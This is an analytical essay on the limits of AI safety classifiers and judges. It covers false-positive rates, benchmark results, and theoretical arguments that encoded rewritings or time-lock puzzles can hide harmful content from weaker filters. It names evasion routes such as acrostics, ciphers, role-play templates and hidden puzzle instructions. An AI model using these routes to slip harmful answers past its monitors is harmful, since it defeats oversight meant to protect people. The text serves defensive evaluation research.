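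Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a method that got answers to all eight questions. Testers also found no such method for the two-stage cascade during its official test, but experts outside the reward programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failing to find a method in a fixed number of hours is therefore only evidence about attackers with similar skill and time.

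### Why a small false positive rate matters

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of exchanges that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

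Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of which are harmful (an invented number), and the classifier catches 95 of those. The false positive rates are Anthropic's figures for the prototype, the later 2025 version and the final 2026 version, assuming that every refusal they include was a mistake.

| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Correct share of blocks |
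|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 95 | about 440,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

Even at 0.05%, five out of six blocks are mistakes. That may be acceptable when the classifier blocks help with weapons that could kill thousands. At 0.38%, it blocks 40 harmless answers for each harmful one, so it does more good than harm only if one harmful answer would do more damage than 40 harmless answers would do good. The same classifier would be hard to justify for blocking rude jokes.

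An overall false refusal rate can also hide a serious problem in one form. If one exchange in a thousand were in Welsh and the classifier wrongly blocked 5% of those, the overall rate would rise by only 0.005 percentage points, and the developer would probably not notice. Developers therefore need to measure the rate separately for each language, as well as for code and encoded text.

People who do specialised work can have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless science requests than their separate classifiers did.

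### A small classifier in ten languages

A response classifier can be small. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, used a small multilingual program to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a classifier with one or two layers to label the embedding safe or unsafe. The training answers were all Qwen2.5-7B's responses to plain HarmBench requests in ten languages, including English and Telugu.

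The table gives the best result for each kind of test, in percent. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that the classifier flagged. The last two rows cover two kinds of prompt designed to bypass safeguards.

| Answers tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain requests | 87 | 92 |
| Five other models, plain requests | 55 | 89 |
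| All six models, logic-based prompts | 78 | 99 |
| All six models, optimised prompts | 89 | 89 |

The classifier caught about nine in ten unsafe answers in every row, even though its training data included no answers to prompts of the last two kinds. This supports the idea that answers are easier to judge than requests, because a harmful answer still looks harmful even when the wording of the request changes a great deal.

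The drop in precision to 55% looks like a failure to generalise to other models, but base rates may explain much of it. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has a precision of 90% if half the answers are unsafe, and only 61% if 15% are. The five other models gave unsafe answers to about 15% of the plain requests on average, compared with 23% for Qwen2.5-7B. (The exact shares in the test were higher, because Atil and colleagues also counted invalid answers as unsafe.)

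The best results are also slightly inflated, because they were picked from 18 versions of the classifier compared on the same test answers. The gap between the best and worst languages varied a lot from version to version. The classifier had already seen all ten languages, so the study doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

Atil and colleagues also tried giving the classifier extra information, such as the emotion or sentiment of an answer. The original request was the only addition that significantly improved results with all three embedding programs. This finding independently supports exchange classifiers, and it comes from a system thousands of times simpler than Anthropic's.

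### Seven judges and 21 transformations

A benchmark in Chinese gave much worse results. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, wrote 538 risky requests and altered them in 21 ways to produce another 8,877. They gave all the requests to four large models and had seven safety judges label each request and answer together. The table shows the judges' results on the altered requests, in percent.

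| Judge | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4 | 6.8 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1 | 8.1 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| WildGuard | 23.1 | 3.1 |

Even the best judge missed more than a third of the unsafe answers. Six of the seven judges were 81–84% accurate overall, but about 80% of the answers were safe, so a program that labelled everything safe would have done almost as well. WildGuard, a common judge in refusal research, missed more than three quarters of the unsafe answers, so a study that relied on it for material like this would greatly underestimate the harmful-response rate.

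The errors depended heavily on the transformation. The hardest cases were acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. A judge that reads a poem line by line may find only harmless text. On the two transformations that used acrostics, no judge caught more than 26.4% of the unsafe answers, and the worst caught about 1%.

PolyGuard made the opposite mistake. On three templates that asked the model to play a role or pretend to be in a special mode, it flagged between 98.66% and 99.95% of the safe answers. Most of those answers were presumably refusals or harmless replies, so PolyGuard seems to have judged the template instead of the answer. Its recall on these templates was high, but that doesn't show it could tell harmful answers from safe ones, because it flagged nearly all of both.

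Some of the judges' other errors are disagreements about policy. In one example, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses talk of its dangers, and the model translates it faithfully. Yang and colleagues label the answer unsafe because it reproduces a harmful message. YuFeng-XGuard labels it safe, which is consistent with OpenAI's rule on translating a user's own text. Each judge was built around its own definition of harm, so a low score partly measures how much that definition differs from the benchmark's.

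The reference labels are also uncertain. Three strong models proposed them, a fourth reviewed the disagreements, and human experts checked samples. Even this more careful process often couldn't settle whether an encoded exchange was safe. It labeled 465 answers "disputed", and 365 of those came from two transformations that involved encoded text.

The benchmark contains no ordinary harmless requests, so its false positive rates are not false refusal rates. It also doesn't directly contradict Atil and colleagues' results, because their classifier learned from labels like those in the test and judged answers that were mostly in readable language. Together, the two studies suggest that a judge can handle a change in an answer's language much more easily than a change that hides the answer's content.

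### Can a judge rely on the answer alone?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no judge can reliably decide whether an answer is acceptable from its text alone. The argument has four premises:

1. If a text is unacceptable, any reversible rewriting of it is also unacceptable when the reader knows how to reverse it.
2. The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user describes.
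3. The judge receives only the answer and doesn't know which rewritings the user can reverse.
4. Some texts are acceptable and others are not.

For any acceptable text, such as a pancake recipe, and any unacceptable one, some reversible rule swaps the two. The recipe might therefore be an encoded form of the unacceptable text, and by the first premise the judge would have to reject it. The same reasoning applies to every acceptable text, which contradicts the fourth premise, so a judge must allow everything or nothing.

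The first premise applies the principle of stable judgment to answers, and it is reasonable. Models come closer to satisfying the second premise every year as they get stronger, especially if they can run code. The weak step in the argument is from "might be" to "must reject". A judge that works with probabilities can allow a pancake recipe because hardly anyone has a code that turns it into something dangerous.

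A code that swaps one particular recipe for one particular set of instructions is also useless to someone who doesn't already have the instructions, since they would need them to write the code. A practical code has to work on text the user hasn't seen, and simple codes of that kind usually produce odd-looking text, which gives the judge a reason to be suspicious. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often won't know in advance what the model would write or what the judge would allow.

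The third premise is the easiest to remove. The user normally has to describe the code to the model, so a classifier that reads the whole exchange also receives the description. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover judges that consider the request and answer together, or judges that read the model's internal state.

They argue that such judges still face a different obstacle. A description of a code can be a computer program, and Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, shows that no procedure can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and a judge can reject a program it can't understand. But the difficulty remains in practice, as the long contest between virus writers and antivirus software shows.

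### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a different limit, which concerns computing power. Their main theorem is about filters on requests, and it also needs four premises:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internal workings.
2. Harmless prompts vary enough for someone to hide a message in the choice of wording.
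3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.
4. The model looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the instructions inside.

Under these conditions, the filter can't distinguish prompts with hidden instructions from harmless ones, because it would have to solve the puzzle, and only the model has enough time to do that.

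The best-known time-lock puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Here $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. With $n = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 5$, squaring 2 five times and keeping the remainder each time gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4, which is the answer. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, $2^5 = 32$, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, keep the remainder, 12, and calculate $2^{12} \bmod 33$, which is also 4. With enormous primes and billions of squarings, this shortcut still takes only a moment, while the full calculation takes as long as the puzzle's maker chose.

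The fourth premise is contrived, as Ball and colleagues admit. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but no ordinary chatbot searches its prompts for mathematical puzzles. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. Their result is best read as proof that no weaker filter can be safe for every possible model, not as an estimate of how often filters fail. The more ordinary version of the problem, in which a model reads a cipher that a weaker filter can't, doesn't require puzzles.

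Rewriting the prompt [before judging it](#) might disrupt the hidden message, which depends on the exact wording. Ball and colleagues prove that some rewriting filters also fail, but the proof covers only edits that a hidden watermark could survive. A thorough paraphrase may change the prompt more than that. It would help only if the model then answered the paraphrase, since the original prompt would still contain the puzzle.

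An output classifier could also catch this model if the model replied in plain English. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a further theorem about judges that receive both the prompt and the answer. The theorem covers judges with more computing time than the model, as long as they run in polynomial time, which is too little to break the puzzle. For any model, the researchers construct another whose answers look just like the first one's but count as harmful.

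The definition of harm relies on an imaginary oracle that can solve puzzles far too long for any real computer. An answer is harmful if the oracle finds a harmful message inside it. But nobody who wanted to use that message could extract it, so this is not the kind of harm that comes from answering an encoded request. The oracle makes more sense as a stand-in for consequences that nobody can foresee, such as those of a complicated business plan, which judges will struggle to assess in any language.

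### Whether the cryptographic assumption still stands

Both theorems about filters rely on time-lock puzzles. The puzzle above, like RSA encryption, depends on factoring being hard, because anyone who could factor $n$ quickly could take the shortcut. It also needs the stronger assumption that nobody can speed up the repeated squaring another way. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle.

Recent news has cast doubt on this assumption, but nobody has publicly refuted it. On December 2, 2026, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and government guidance still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda takes the guidance as a sign that some elliptic curves, a different basis for encryption,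 are broken or weaker than experts thought, but he says RSA might be fine for now (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, however, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*).

The theorems don't depend on RSA alone. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) lists several other foundations for time-lock puzzles, including problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It describes the lattice versions as plausibly secure against quantum computers. Anthropic's recent research lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, but Matishak and Martin report that the findings have no practical consequences for today's systems.

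The assumption still stands, but it is less secure than it was a year ago. If every known kind of time-lock puzzle failed, these two theorems would lose their support, but filters wouldn't become any better at reading unfamiliar text. Ball and colleagues also prove limits under weaker assumptions for models that share a secret with a malicious user or publish an encryption key.

### What the replies cost

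The simplest reply to both arguments is to block any answer that the judge can't read. This does less harm than blocking unreadable requests, because the system can first prompt the model to answer again in plain language. The rule would still block some encoded data that programmers need, and answers in any language that the judge reads badly. It would also miss a readable answer that hides another message, such as an acrostic.

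A developer can instead give the judge as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts then no longer applies, and the judge should be able to read nearly everything that the model can. But running a second model of the same size on every exchange could roughly double the computation required, whereas Sharma and colleagues' smaller classifiers added 23.7%. A cascade requires much less, but the strong judge never receives exchanges that the weak one classifies as harmless.

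Ball and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a judge as capable as the model must itself be trustworthy. They ask why a developer who knows how to build such a judge wouldn't use it to answer the questions. One answer is that the judge only has to score exchanges, which a developer can test more easily than everything a chatbot does. But a judge built from the same model may have the same blind spots, such as failing to recognise harm in certain languages.

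Reading the model's activations avoids most of the extra computation. If the model has decoded a request in order to answer it, its activations should contain some trace of the meaning, and a probe can check for that trace without decoding the request again. Neither impossibility argument applies to this method, because both assume that the judge has no access to the model's internals. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a probe and a separate classifier made somewhat different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

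The savings come with other drawbacks. Only someone with access to the model's internals can build a probe, so a company that rents a model from another company usually can't. The developer has to train a new probe for each new model. A probe can also inherit the model's weaknesses, as Balani and Panda's poor results in Amharic suggest. Training the probe on more languages might help, but only where the model represents the harm clearly enough for a probe to detect it.
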